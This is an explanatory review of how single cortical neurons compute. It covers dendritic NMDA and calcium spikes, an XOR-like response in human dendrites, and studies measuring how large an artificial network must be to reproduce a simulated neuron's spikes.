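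Drugs that block NMDA receptors abolished the superlinear effect in seven of ten cells and cut it by about 80 per cent in the other three, where sodium channels may have produced the remaining effect. The two inputs could arrive up to 40 ms apart and still reinforce each other.

The data did not perfectly fit the model of Poirazi and colleagues, which treated each thin terminal branch as one subunit. In the slices, inputs more than about 80 micrometres apart on a single branch added linearly, so the subunit seems to be a sliding window of a few tens of micrometres. The experiment also used inputs too weak to make the cell fire, on one or two branches at a time, which is very different from the input a cortical cell receives in a living brain.

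Branches with their own thresholds let a neuron compute things that no single artificial unit can. Suppose a cell should respond to a red circle and a blue square, but not to a red square or a blue circle, with one input each for red, blue, circle and square. A single unit with threshold θ would need w_red + w_circle > θ and w_blue + w_square > θ, but also w_red + w_square ≤ θ and w_blue + w_circle ≤ θ. Adding the first two inequalities puts the sum of all four weights above 2θ, while adding the last two puts it at or below 2θ, so no weights work. A two-layer neuron can do it if red and circle sit side by side on one branch and blue and square on another. If each input is worth 1 and neighbours active together are amplified 2.6 times, the right pairs give 5.2 and the wrong pairs give 2, so any threshold in between works. This requires the right synapses to end up next to each other, which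 depends on how the brain wires itself.

The two-layer description may also apply to inhibitory cells. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* models basket cells, a common inhibitory type, with two kinds of hidden unit, because some of their dendrites sum their inputs superlinearly and others sublinearly.

### The order of inputs

A neuron's response also depends on the order in which its inputs fire, because signals from the tip of a dendrite take longer to reach the cell body than signals from nearby. Suppose inputs at the tip, middle and base of a branch take 6, 4 and 2 ms to arrive. If they fire in that order, 2 ms apart, all three arrive together at 6 ms. In the reverse order they arrive at 2, 6 and 10 ms, and the peak voltage at the cell body is much lower. Cable theory therefore predicts that even a passive dendrite responds most strongly to inputs that fire in order from tip to base.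 A point neuron with the same three weights gives the same peak for both orders.

In 2010, Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser tested whether cortical pyramidal cells respond differently depending on the order in which a dendrite receives its inputs. They used laser pulses to release glutamate at a row of points along a single dendrite, in one order and then in reverse. The response at the cell body was larger, and the cell was more likely to fire, when the sequence ran from the tip inwards. Passive delay along the dendrite explained only part of the difference. A given current produces a bigger local voltage near the thin tip than near the base, so inputs that begin at the tip unblock more NMDA receptors, which stay active while the later inputs arrive. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, accordingly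 describe dendrites rich in NMDA receptors as temporal filters that can tell sequences apart without an extra network layer.

### Calcium spikes and the two ends of the cell

NMDA spikes act within one branch, but the calcium spike of the layer 5 pyramidal cell connects the cell's two main input regions, the basal dendrites and the apical dendrite. Spruston (2008) treats these regions as distinct domains. In 1999, Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann found in slices of rat cortex that this spike couples inputs that arrive at different layers.

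Signals from the tuft at the top of the apical dendrite mostly fade before they reach the cell body, whereas input to the basal dendrites easily makes the cell fire. When a spike travelling back up the apical dendrite coincides with tuft input, it triggers a calcium spike, which makes the cell fire a burst of spikes. Basal input alone tends to produce isolated spikes, and tuft input alone often produces none. A burst therefore indicates that basal and tuft input arrived at about the same time, and the cells that receive it can in principle distinguish it from a single spike.

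Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Layer 5 Pyramidal Neuron*, scattered groups of synapses over the basal and tuft dendrites of a model based on Hay's, then fitted a simpler formula to the model's firing. They present the result as coincidence detection through bursting. In sensory areas, the basal dendrites receive much of the sensory input and the tuft receives many connections from other parts of the cortex, so some theorists suggest that a burst signals agreement between sensory input and what the rest of the brain expects. The cell's mechanism is well established in slices, but this interpretation is much less so.

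The tuft also has thin branches that produce their own NMDA spikes. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019, *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*) describe the tuft dendrites as functional subunits modulated by feedback. If the tuft works as a small network and passes its result to the rest of the cell, the whole cell is at least three layers deep. Calcium that enters during these spikes also helps change the strength of individual synapses, so the spikes may serve learning as well as computation.

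### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the standard example of a task beyond a single artificial unit. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Say the unit responds when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. XOR then requires all of the following:

- Neither input active, no response: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first active, response: w₁ > θ
- Only the second active, response: w₂ > θ
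- Both active, no response: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth line, so no choice of weights works. The same proof covers ReLU, the sigmoid and every other function that never falls as its input grows, because requiring the output to be above some level amounts to requiring the sum to be above some threshold.

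The S-shaped branches of the two-layer neuron do not solve this problem if both inputs are excitatory. Adding an excitatory input never lowers a branch's output or the sum of the branches, so the cell must respond at least as strongly to both inputs as to either one alone. Inhibition could solve the problem, but the brain would need another neuron to convert one of the inputs into an inhibitory signal, so the solution would be a network rather than a single neuron.

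Gidon and colleagues found a dendritic response that falls as the input gets stronger. They cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from brain tissue removed during surgery on 27 patients with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. In pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3, the upper part of the cortex that is especially thick in humans, they put one electrode on the cell body and another on the apical dendrite. Injecting current into the dendrite often set off spikes that began there, averaging 44 mV high and 4.4 ms wide. Blocking sodium channels did not stop these spikes in any of four cells, and blocking calcium channels abolished them in all five cells tested.

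These calcium spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them. Across 12 dendrites, their height fell roughly exponentially as the current rose above this threshold, with a mean decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not.

With those figures the XOR calculation takes one line. Let each input alone deliver exactly the threshold current, counted as 1, and let the spike's relative height be zero below threshold and e^(−(I − 1)/0.39) above it:

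| Inputs active | Total current I | Relative spike height |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0.08 |

Anything that responds only to spikes of more than half the full height computes XOR. The inputs must be close to the right strength, however. An input that is 30 per cent too strong produces a spike of 0.46 of the full height on its own, which is below the cutoff, and an input slightly too weak produces no spike.

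Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the operation in a compartmental model of a reconstructed human cell, with two sets of 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of the apical dendrite. Either set alone triggered a calcium spike, but both together produced only a diminished one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the spike, so in this model inhibition made the dendrite more excitable. The main version of the model imposed the hump with a formula fitted to the recordings rather than deriving it from ion channels, although Gidon and colleagues also supplied a biophysical model.

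The recordings establish the hump-shaped response for current that an electrode injects steadily. The XOR is an inference from that response, and it applies to the dendrite, not necessarily to the neuron's output. In Gidon's scheme the cell body computes OR, firing for either input or both. In 17 of 37 cells, dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body, and in the other 20 they stayed in the dendrite. Of the 12 cells whose dendritic spikes repeated and reached the cell body, four fired less when the dendritic current increased. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) states that these cells can perform XOR, but the evidence it illustrates is the same model.

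The tissue came from surgical patients, so disease might explain the spikes. This is unlikely, because Gidon and colleagues took tissue from outside the seizure focus or tumour and found the spikes in cells from both epilepsy and tumour patients. It is unclear whether the spikes are unique to humans. Rodent cells from the same layers had not shown them, but Larkum, the senior author, noted in a news item republished by ECN, a Berlin neuroscience centre, that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species.

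Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, found that human cells produce NMDA spikes less readily than rodent cells, because human dendrites are wider and a given current changes their voltage less. The 2025 review cites a model in which a human layer 2/3 cell could hold about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Both can be true because a larger dendritic tree has room for more compartments, even if each one is harder to set off.

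### In the living brain

In a brain slice, an experimenter activates a few synapses while the rest are quiet, whereas a cortical neuron in a living animal receives thousands of constantly varying inputs. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, showed that a neuron's response in the first situation is a poor guide to its response in the second. They took a detailed model of a layer 2/3 cell and varied the strength of its NMDA receptors relative to its AMPA receptors. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses were activated in turn, as in a slice experiment, one version of the model summed its inputs superlinearly, one about linearly and one sublinearly. Under input meant to resemble that of a living brain, with more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses at fluctuating rates, the three behaved almost identically.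 A fourth version differed from the linear one only in that its NMDA receptors became less responsive with repeated use. The slice-style test could not distinguish these two versions, but they diverged sharply under the realistic input.

Ujfalussy and colleagues then asked how simple a description could be and still predict the voltage at the model's cell body. They first adjusted the model's input until its dendrites matched voltage recordings from dendrites in the visual cortex of living mice, including long plateaus that appeared when the mice saw particular patterns. Adding all the inputs linearly and applying a single nonlinear function to the total gave a prediction accuracy above 90 per cent. This description is close to a point neuron with some memory of recent input. Two other cell types gave similar results.

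The 2018 work of Ujfalussy and colleagues is the best argument that dendritic nonlinearities matter less than slice experiments suggest. But it concerns the voltage below threshold, and a cell that fires once or twice a second may owe those spikes to moments that the simple description misses. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) needed a seven-layer network to try to predict every spike of a layer 5 model to the millisecond. Ujfalussy and colleagues also had to work with a model, because in 2018 nobody could record all of a neuron's inputs and its output together in a living animal. Their simulated input rests on assumptions about how synapses with similar preferences cluster on the dendritic tree.

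Recordings from awake animals show that dendrites are active, but the findings differ on how independently of the cell body they act. In 2017 Jason Moore, Mayank Mehta and colleagues reported that dendrites in the cortex of freely moving rats spiked several times more often than cell bodies do, which would mean that most dendritic spikes never reach the axon. Their electrodes sat outside the cells, so they had to infer that the signals came from dendrites. In 2019 Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues imaged calcium in layer 5 cells of awake mice and found that the apical dendrite and the cell body were active together most of the time, whether or not the animal was running or looking at a pattern. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods, because calcium imaging is too slow to resolve single brief spikes and the experiments looked at different parts of the dendritic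 tree. No such recordings exist for the human calcium spikes. Larkum said "we are missing the information about how they operate", which slices cannot provide.

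## How large an artificial network it takes to copy one neuron

The two-layer formula of Poirazi and colleagues predicts a simulated cell's average firing rate, and the descriptions that Ujfalussy and colleagues tested predict its voltage between spikes. Predicting the exact milliseconds in which a cell will fire from its inputs alone is harder. Beniaguev and colleagues, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, trained artificial networks to do this for simulated neurons and looked for a small network that succeeded. Their March 2020 preprint and September 2021 journal article give somewhat different network sizes. Their numbers below are from the preprint unless labelled as the journal's.

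### Training a network to imitate a simulated cell

Beniaguev and colleagues sent random input spikes into a simulated neuron and recorded its output spikes and the voltage at its cell body. They represented the input as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each synapse and a column for each millisecond. The artificial network received the part of this table leading up to a given moment and predicted the probability that the neuron would fire at that moment and the voltage at its cell body. They trained the network by backpropagation to match the simulation on both outputs, then tested it on simulations kept out of training.

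They tried this first on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory inputs and a time constant of 20 ms. A network with a single hidden unit that saw the last 80 ms of input was enough. The network's design did not distinguish excitatory from inhibitory inputs, but training gave the 80 excitatory inputs positive weights and the 20 inhibitory inputs negative weights. The weights also shrank exponentially for inputs further in the past, and the neuron's time constant can be calculated from the rate. An input that arrived 20 ms ago has 37 per cent of the effect of one that arrives now, and after 80 ms less than 2 per cent is left, so a longer window would have added little.

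A cell that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore judged spike predictions by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher predicted spike probability than a randomly chosen millisecond without one. A network that always predicts silence scores only 0.5. The single hidden unit scored 0.9971 on the integrate-and-fire neuron, so on average about three of every 1,000 silent milliseconds ranked above a given spike.

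### Seven layers for one cell

Beniaguev and colleagues next tried to copy Hay and colleagues' detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, which includes a calcium spike in the apical dendrite. They placed one excitatory synapse, with AMPA and NMDA receptors, and one inhibitory synapse on each of the model's 639 compartments, for a total of 1,278 inputs. Each synapse represented several real ones. At most, the input matched what a cell would receive from 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second. The input rates varied randomly over time, and the cell fired about once a second on average.

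Fully connected networks of many widths and depths failed to fit this cell. Such a network reads the whole input window in its first layer, and its later layers have no separate access to time. A temporal convolutional network did fit. Each unit in its first layer, called a channel, is a template that covers all the inputs over a short stretch of time. The network slides the template along the input and computes, at every millisecond t,

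output of channel c at time t = f( Σ_s Σ_k w_csk · x_s(t − k) + b_c )

where x_s is the input at synapse s, k counts milliseconds into the past, and w and b are the channel's weights and bias. The weights are the same at every t, so a channel responds to its pattern whenever the pattern occurs. With 128 channels, the first layer turns the input into 128 signals that vary over time. The next layer slides its own templates over those signals, and each further layer can combine events from a longer stretch of the past.

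A network with seven layers of 128 channels reproduced the cell well. The table compares this result with those for smaller networks and for a version of the cell whose excitatory synapses had only AMPA receptors. The last column shows how many of 1,000 silent milliseconds rank above an average spike.

| Simulated cell | Artificial network | AUC | Silent ms ranked above a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
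| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 | 3 |
| Layer 5, with NMDA receptors | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 | 9 |
| Layer 5, with NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 | 23 |
| Layer 5, without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 | 9 |
| Layer 5, without NMDA receptors | 4 layers of 64 channels | 0.9959 | 4 |

The seven-layer network also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 mV. An AUC of 0.99 does not mean the network gets 99 out of 100 spikes right, although Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* described the result as 99 per cent accuracy. To turn the network's probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a cutoff at which 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds give a false alarm. For this cell, that is about two false alarms for every real spike.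 Some of these may be real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time, because a spike predicted 1 ms late counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

The NMDA result is the most informative in the table. Without NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer copied the cell as well as a seven-layer network had copied it with them, even though the cell kept its branching shape, calcium channels and occasional calcium spikes. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the cell without NMDA receptors needed more input spikes to keep firing once a second. But that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0.9769 and 0.9913.

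The weights of the trained networks suggest part of the explanation. When the cell had no NMDA receptors, the network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, indicating that input there hardly affected when the cell fired. When the cell had them, some channels responded mainly to the tuft, over a window of about 40 ms. NMDA receptors thus made the cell's firing depend on a distant part of the dendritic tree and on input from further back in time.

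Beniaguev and colleagues also found that four hidden units were enough to fit a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from the cell model that Branco, Clark and Häusser had used to study the order of inputs. One of the units responded most strongly to inputs that ran from the tip towards the cell body, as Rall's theory predicts. They had trained this network only on random input, but when they activated the nine synapses one after another in various orders, its predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulation, compared with 0.86 for an index that Branco and colleagues had proposed. So the network had generalised beyond its training examples.

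Beniaguev and colleagues report in their journal abstract that copying the layer 5 cell takes a network of five to eight layers, and that the network also did well on inputs far outside its training data. Popular accounts have converted this into a number of artificial neurons. Quanta Magazine gave about 1,000, and *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues work, gives 600 to 900. Layers of 128 channels would explain both figures, since five layers make 640 channels, seven 896 and eight 1,024. But counting channels makes the network sound much smaller than it is, because each channel in the first layer has tens of thousands of weights, one for every input at every millisecond it covers.

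### The same accuracy with far fewer weights

If the first-layer templates reach back 50 ms, for example, that layer alone has 1,278 × 50 × 128 weights, or about 8.2 million. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, put the total for the convolutional network at about 10 million. They suspected that much of this came from using a convolutional network, which must store the recent past and learn separate weights for each moment of it. A neuron retains its past only in its present state, such as its voltage and how open its channels are.

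Their model, the ELM neuron, works in the same way. It is recurrent, meaning that its state at one moment feeds into the calculation for the next. Each input spike leaves a trace that fades with a time constant of 5 ms. A small network with one hidden layer of 40 ReLU units receives the 1,278 traces together with the current values of 20 memory units, and calculates a change Δm for each memory unit. The memory then updates according to

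m(new) = κ · m(old) + λ(1 − κ) · Δm, with κ = e^(−1/τ)

for steps of 1 ms, where τ is the unit's own time constant in milliseconds and λ, set to 10, scales the changes. With τ at 25 ms, κ is 0.96, so a memory unit keeps 96 per cent of its value from one millisecond to the next and 37 per cent after 25 ms. This is the leak of an integrate-and-fire neuron, repeated 20 times with different speeds. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted spike probability and voltage. Training sets the weights and the 20 time constants.

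Nearly all of the ELM neuron's 53,000 parameters are the 1,278 × 40 weights that connect the input traces to the hidden layer. Spieler and colleagues reduced this number in a branched version, which computes weighted sums over 45 overlapping groups of 100 neighbouring inputs, called "branches", and passes only those sums to the hidden layer. The branches use 4,500 weights, and their connections to the hidden layer use 1,800. The whole model has about 8,100 parameters.

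Spieler and colleagues trained both versions on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released, and counted a fit as good enough if its AUC reached 0.991, the level of the original convolutional network. They also trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design from the 1990s, and an ordinary integrate-and-fire neuron:

| Model fitted to the layer 5 cell | Trainable parameters | AUC |
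|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Branched ELM neuron, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Branched ELM neuron, 20 memory units | 8,100 | 0.992 |
| ELM neuron, 20 memory units | 53,000 | 0.992 |
| LSTM, 50 hidden units | 266,000 | 0.991 |
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The smallest model that passed has nearly 1,900 times fewer parameters than the convolutional network. Even the LSTM, which was not designed to model neurons, has almost 40 times fewer.

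Spieler and colleagues then removed or altered parts of the ELM neuron to find out which ones it needed. Accurate fits needed between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables in an integrate-and-fire or Izhikevich neuron. The memory needed time constants of at least about 25 ms, although giving every unit the same 25 ms worked nearly as well as a mixture. Removing the hidden layer, so that the inputs were just added up, made the fit much worse. Limiting λ, and so how fast the memory could change, also made it worse.

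The branched version of the model lost accuracy when its groups no longer consisted of neighbouring synapses. It did not need a nonlinear function within each branch, and adding one made the results slightly worse. Spieler and colleagues take this as support for nearly linear computation within branches, which fits the inner sum of the two-layer formula. The result is weaker evidence about a real branch, because the hidden layer can supply the nonlinearity afterwards. Each branch in the model is also only a window over 100 neighbouring entries in a list of inputs, not a branch of the cell.

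### Why network size gives only an upper bound

Finding a network that copies the cell to an AUC of 0.991 proves only that the smallest network able to do so is no bigger. A smaller one may exist that training missed, or that belongs to a type of network nobody tried. Beniaguev and colleagues made this point in their preprint, where they called their measure an upper bound. They released their data so that others could look for more compact models, of which the ELM neuron is one.

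The number of layers needed to copy a neuron, like the number of weights, depends on the type of network. The ELM neuron has one hidden layer but runs it again every millisecond, so a signal can pass through it 100 times in 100 ms, and the network could be counted as having one layer or 100. Michael London told Quanta Magazine that a single layer might be enough if it had vastly more units, though training it would probably take much more data and time. In the same article, the DeepMind researcher Timothy Lillicrap suggested that a 50-layer image classifier might correspond to ten biological neurons in sequence. This assumes five layers per neuron, a figure that holds only for one type of network.

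The size needed also depends on the accuracy required. An ELM neuron with 39,000 parameters reached an AUC of 0.990, just below the 0.991 reached by a version with 53,000. Larger ELM neurons and LSTMs levelled off at about 0.9925, and Spieler and colleagues suspect that the last part of the error comes from unpredictability in the data. The measure of size matters as well, because the branched ELM neuron has about seven times fewer parameters than the plain one but needs only three times fewer arithmetic operations.

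An integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data, with a weight for every input, reached only 0.912, meaning it ranked about 88 out of 1,000 silent milliseconds above an average spike. A linear model with one memory unit and no reset reached 0.926. So the simulated cell does something that a point neuron of this kind cannot imitate. A nonlinear model of about 5,300 parameters can imitate it, and these experiments don't show that millions are needed.

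The ELM neuron also did well on tasks unrelated to copying a cell. A single ELM neuron with 150 memory units and roughly 100,000 parameters judged whether a path connects two dots in an image. It received the image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and reached 77 per cent accuracy, while a standard transformer failed at the task. Spieler and colleagues warn against concluding that a cortical neuron could do the same. The models used for these tasks are larger than the one that copies the cell, and they learned by backpropagation through time. This method steps backwards through the whole sequence to work out what contributed to an error, and it is generally considered biologically implausible.

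### The Functional Complexity Index

Since the size of the best network is so hard to find, a later study kept the network fixed and measured how badly it did. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint from January 2025 whose authors include Beniaguev, Segev and London, trained the same three-layer convolutional network, with 128 channels per layer, on 24 different simulated cells. The worse it predicts a cell's spikes, the more complex they consider the cell. They convert the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

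FCI = log₁₀(1000 · (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 · (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is log₁₀(100), or 2. The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. Aizenbud and colleagues expected AUCs to fall roughly between these two values.

For one human cell from layers 2 and 3, the network's AUC was 0.99277. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.00723, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 7.23. The base-10 logarithm of 7.23 is 0.859, and half of that is the index, 0.43. For a rat cell from the same layers, the AUC was 0.99763, which gives 2.37, a logarithm of 0.375 and an index of 0.19.

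The index is logarithmic, so a difference of 0.5 always means a tenfold difference in 1 − AUC. The human cell scored 0.43 and the rat cell 0.19, and that gap of 0.24 means the network's error was about three times as large for the human cell. Dividing the scores does not show that the human cell is 2.3 times as complex as the rat cell.

Aizenbud and colleagues modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 in each species. They adjusted each cell's input rates until it fired about once a second, so that differences in firing rate would not be mistaken for differences in complexity. They simulated 12,000 runs of 10 seconds each, used 10,000 for training, and trained the network three times from different random starting weights.

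The human cells averaged 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244 in both the preprint and the journal version, which appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the accompanying collection of trained networks, lists the article's 24 values, which range from 0.31 to 0.43 for the human cells and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's error was about twice as large on the average human cell as on the average rat cell.

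The gap between species is much larger than the noise from training, but the differences between layers are less certain. In the preprint, layer 5 cells were the most complex in rats, while in humans layer 2/3 cells were more complex than those of layers 4 and 5. Each published value is the lowest index from three training runs, and the runs can differ a good deal. For one rat layer 5 cell, they gave 0.251, 0.270 and 0.315. That spread is wider than the difference between the rat averages for layer 5 (0.245) and layer 2/3 (0.210), which was barely significant (p = 0.048).

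### Dendritic area and NMDA receptors

The human and rat models differed in cell shape and synaptic properties. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, human cells still scored higher on average, but the difference was much smaller (p = 0.022).

To find out which aspects of shape mattered, they measured 58 features of each dendritic tree. Total dendritic surface area was the best single predictor, explaining 74 per cent of the variance in the index. The number of branches between forks explained only 29 per cent. Adding the length of the longest such branch to the surface area raised the explained variance to 81 per cent, and the best sets of four features reached 88 per cent.

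The results for larger sets of features are less reliable than the result for surface area alone. With 58 features to choose from and only 24 cells, some combination will fit well by luck. The preprint also reports that 23 features explain the index completely, but this is no evidence, because a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can generally fit any 24 points exactly. The surface area result is less prone to this problem, and it makes physical sense because a larger tree has room for more compartments.

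Synapses in the human models had more AMPA and NMDA conductance than those in the rat models, and their NMDA response to voltage was steeper. This steepness is the coefficient of voltage in the formula for the fraction of channels free of magnesium. Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 cells human synapses, rat synapses, or one of two mixtures. Human synapses raised the index significantly in both rat-shaped and human-shaped cells. Rat synapses with the human steepness raised it only slightly, as did human synapses with the rat steepness.

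Aizenbud and colleagues attribute the effect of the synapses mainly to the stronger nonlinearity of human NMDA receptors, but in the mixtures the large effect appeared only when steepness and conductance changed together. Physiologists also disagree about the underlying biology. The preprint cites conflicting evidence from Testa-Silva and colleagues, who found a high threshold for human NMDA spikes.

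### What the index leaves out

In all 24 models, the only voltage-dependent channels outside the synapses are in the cell body and the axon. The dendrites are passive cables with the same electrical properties in every cell. The models therefore lack the calcium spike of the layer 5 cell and the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that few dendritic models with active channels have been checked against recordings. The omission could change the ranking, particularly between layers, because the calcium spike is the best-known dendritic mechanism of layer 5 cells.

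The published AUCs suggest that leaving out active dendritic channels also reduces the number of layers needed. The human cell that was hardest to predict had an AUC of 0.99277, above the 0.991 that Spieler and colleagues used as a threshold. By that standard, three layers are enough for all 24 cells, including one of Hay's rat layer 5 cells, which had an AUC of 0.99706 once its dendrites were made passive. Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven layers for a layer 5 cell with active dendrites. The two studies also used different synapses and inputs, so the active channels may not be the only reason for the difference.

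The index depends on the network that defines it, as Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated some of the work with two and seven layers, the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one human and one rat layer 2/3 cell, and the human cell was harder to copy at every depth tested. But these networks are all convolutional and use only a limited stretch of past input. Some of the difficult cells might be easy to copy with a recurrent benchmark like the ELM neuron.

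The index measures how hard it is for one kind of network to predict one kind of simulation. Larger cells with stronger synapses are harder to predict, but comparing two species cannot show whether people are more intelligent because of this. The press release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem raised that possibility in its title, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*.

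### Copying a simulation under random input

Beniaguev, Spieler, Aizenbud and their colleagues all copied simulations, not living cells. When the journal article came out, the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the work compares a model with a model. A real neuron could be more complex than Hay's simulation. Its synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, which no simulation in these studies reproduces.

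The inputs were also random. In a living brain, neighbouring synapses may receive related signals, which could make a cell harder to copy. Natural input could instead make the cell easier to copy, if it contains only a small part of the patterns that random input covers. Beniaguev and colleagues report that the copy performed well on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests it is accurate but does not show how much of the cell's capacity a brain uses.

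The evidence does not show that a neuron equals a deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues came close to claiming this when they wrote that a layer 5 cell is "equivalent to a deep network with 7 hidden layers". But only the outputs match, and the ELM neuron produces nearly the same outputs by quite different steps.

The preprint describes another difference between the cell and an ordinary deep network. Engineers can train every weight in a deep network. In the network that copies a neuron, only the first-layer weights correspond to synapses, so only they could change when the cell learns. The deeper weights represent the fixed physics of the dendrites. A cortical cell may have the input-output behaviour of a network with several layers, but on this account it cannot learn everything such a network could.

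## Does a neuron's inner complexity matter to the network around it?

A detailed model of a cortical neuron can do things that no single artificial unit can. But these abilities might matter little to a brain, because the input patterns that would reveal them may be rare, or because a network may get the same result from a larger number of simple cells. Recordings from living animals give evidence of how often such patterns occur, and artificial networks built with dendrites show whether extra simple units can replace the dendrites.

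### Simple units fitted to recorded neurons

The best evidence that simple units are enough comes from a study by the physicist Christopher Lynn, posted as a preprint in April 2025 and published in *Nature Physics* in May 2026. Lynn tried to predict one neuron's activity from that of other neurons recorded at the same time, using models in which each input has a separate effect.

The data are tables of ones and zeros showing whether each neuron was active in each short time bin. The table for CA1 in the mouse hippocampus covers 1,485 neurons and 70,338 bins. Lynn measured a neuron's variability by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. The median CA1 neuron was active in 1.27 per cent of bins, which gives an entropy of about 0.098 bits per bin. To explain 90 per cent of that entropy, a model must reduce the remaining uncertainty to about 0.01 bits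 per bin.

Lynn's models use only two kinds of measurement: how often the neuron is active, and how often it is active at the same time as each chosen input. Many models agree with any given set of these measurements. The maximum-entropy principle selects the one that leaves the output as uncertain as the measurements allow, and so assumes nothing beyond them. For an output that is either on or off, this model is

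P(active) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. It is an artificial unit of the kind that was common before ReLU.

In this unit, each active input multiplies the odds of firing by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds are 1 to 99 when all inputs are silent, and that input A multiplies them by five and input B by four. With both active, the odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. A real neuron would fire more often if A and B reinforced each other on one dendritic branch, and less often if it computed the XOR of A and B. Allowing for such combinations can only reduce the remaining uncertainty about whether the neuron fires, so the simple unit gives a lower limit on what the recorded inputs could explain.

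Lynn added inputs one at a time, choosing the most helpful at each step. In the hippocampus, about 214 inputs explained over 90 per cent of the median neuron's variability. In mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs explained 91 per cent. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, five inputs explained 62 per cent. The models also predicted joint activity that Lynn had not fitted. For 99.85 per cent of input pairs in the hippocampus, they predicted how often a neuron was active together with both inputs to within experimental error.

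These inputs are recorded cells that may not have synapses on the neuron they help to predict. CA1 cells get most of their excitatory input from other regions, so the activity of many of the 214 is probably only correlated with the neuron's, and the fitted weights describe those correlations. What the models don't explain could come from combinations of inputs, delayed effects, unrecorded cells or chance.

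The hippocampal time bins are also long, at about 30 ms. Dendrites can distinguish the order of inputs that arrive a few milliseconds apart, but both orders would usually fall in the same bin and look identical in the table. This helps explain why Lynn's result is compatible with the poor performance of the integrate-and-fire neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to a simulated layer 5 cell. That model had to predict spikes to the millisecond from the cell's own synaptic input.

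### Combinations that rarely occur

If an XOR neuron's two inputs are almost never active together, it nearly always behaves as if it computed OR, which a single simple unit can do easily. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, simulated a neuron with four such pairs of inputs, in which both members of a pair were active only 0.5 per cent of the time. A model that ignored combinations of inputs captured 91 per cent of the information that the inputs carried about the output. When all four states of each pair were equally common, the same model captured almost none, although the neuron's rule had not changed.

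They then looked for the same effect in the hippocampal data Lynn had used. For 40 neurons, they found groups of three inputs whose eight on-off combinations all occurred often enough to measure the neuron's response to each. This gave 776 response tables. They kept each table fixed, changed how often the eight combinations occurred, and recalculated the share of the available information that a model without combinations captures. The median share was 75 per cent at the recorded frequencies. It fell to 68 per cent when the three inputs varied independently at their usual rates, and to 46 per cent when all eight combinations were equally common.

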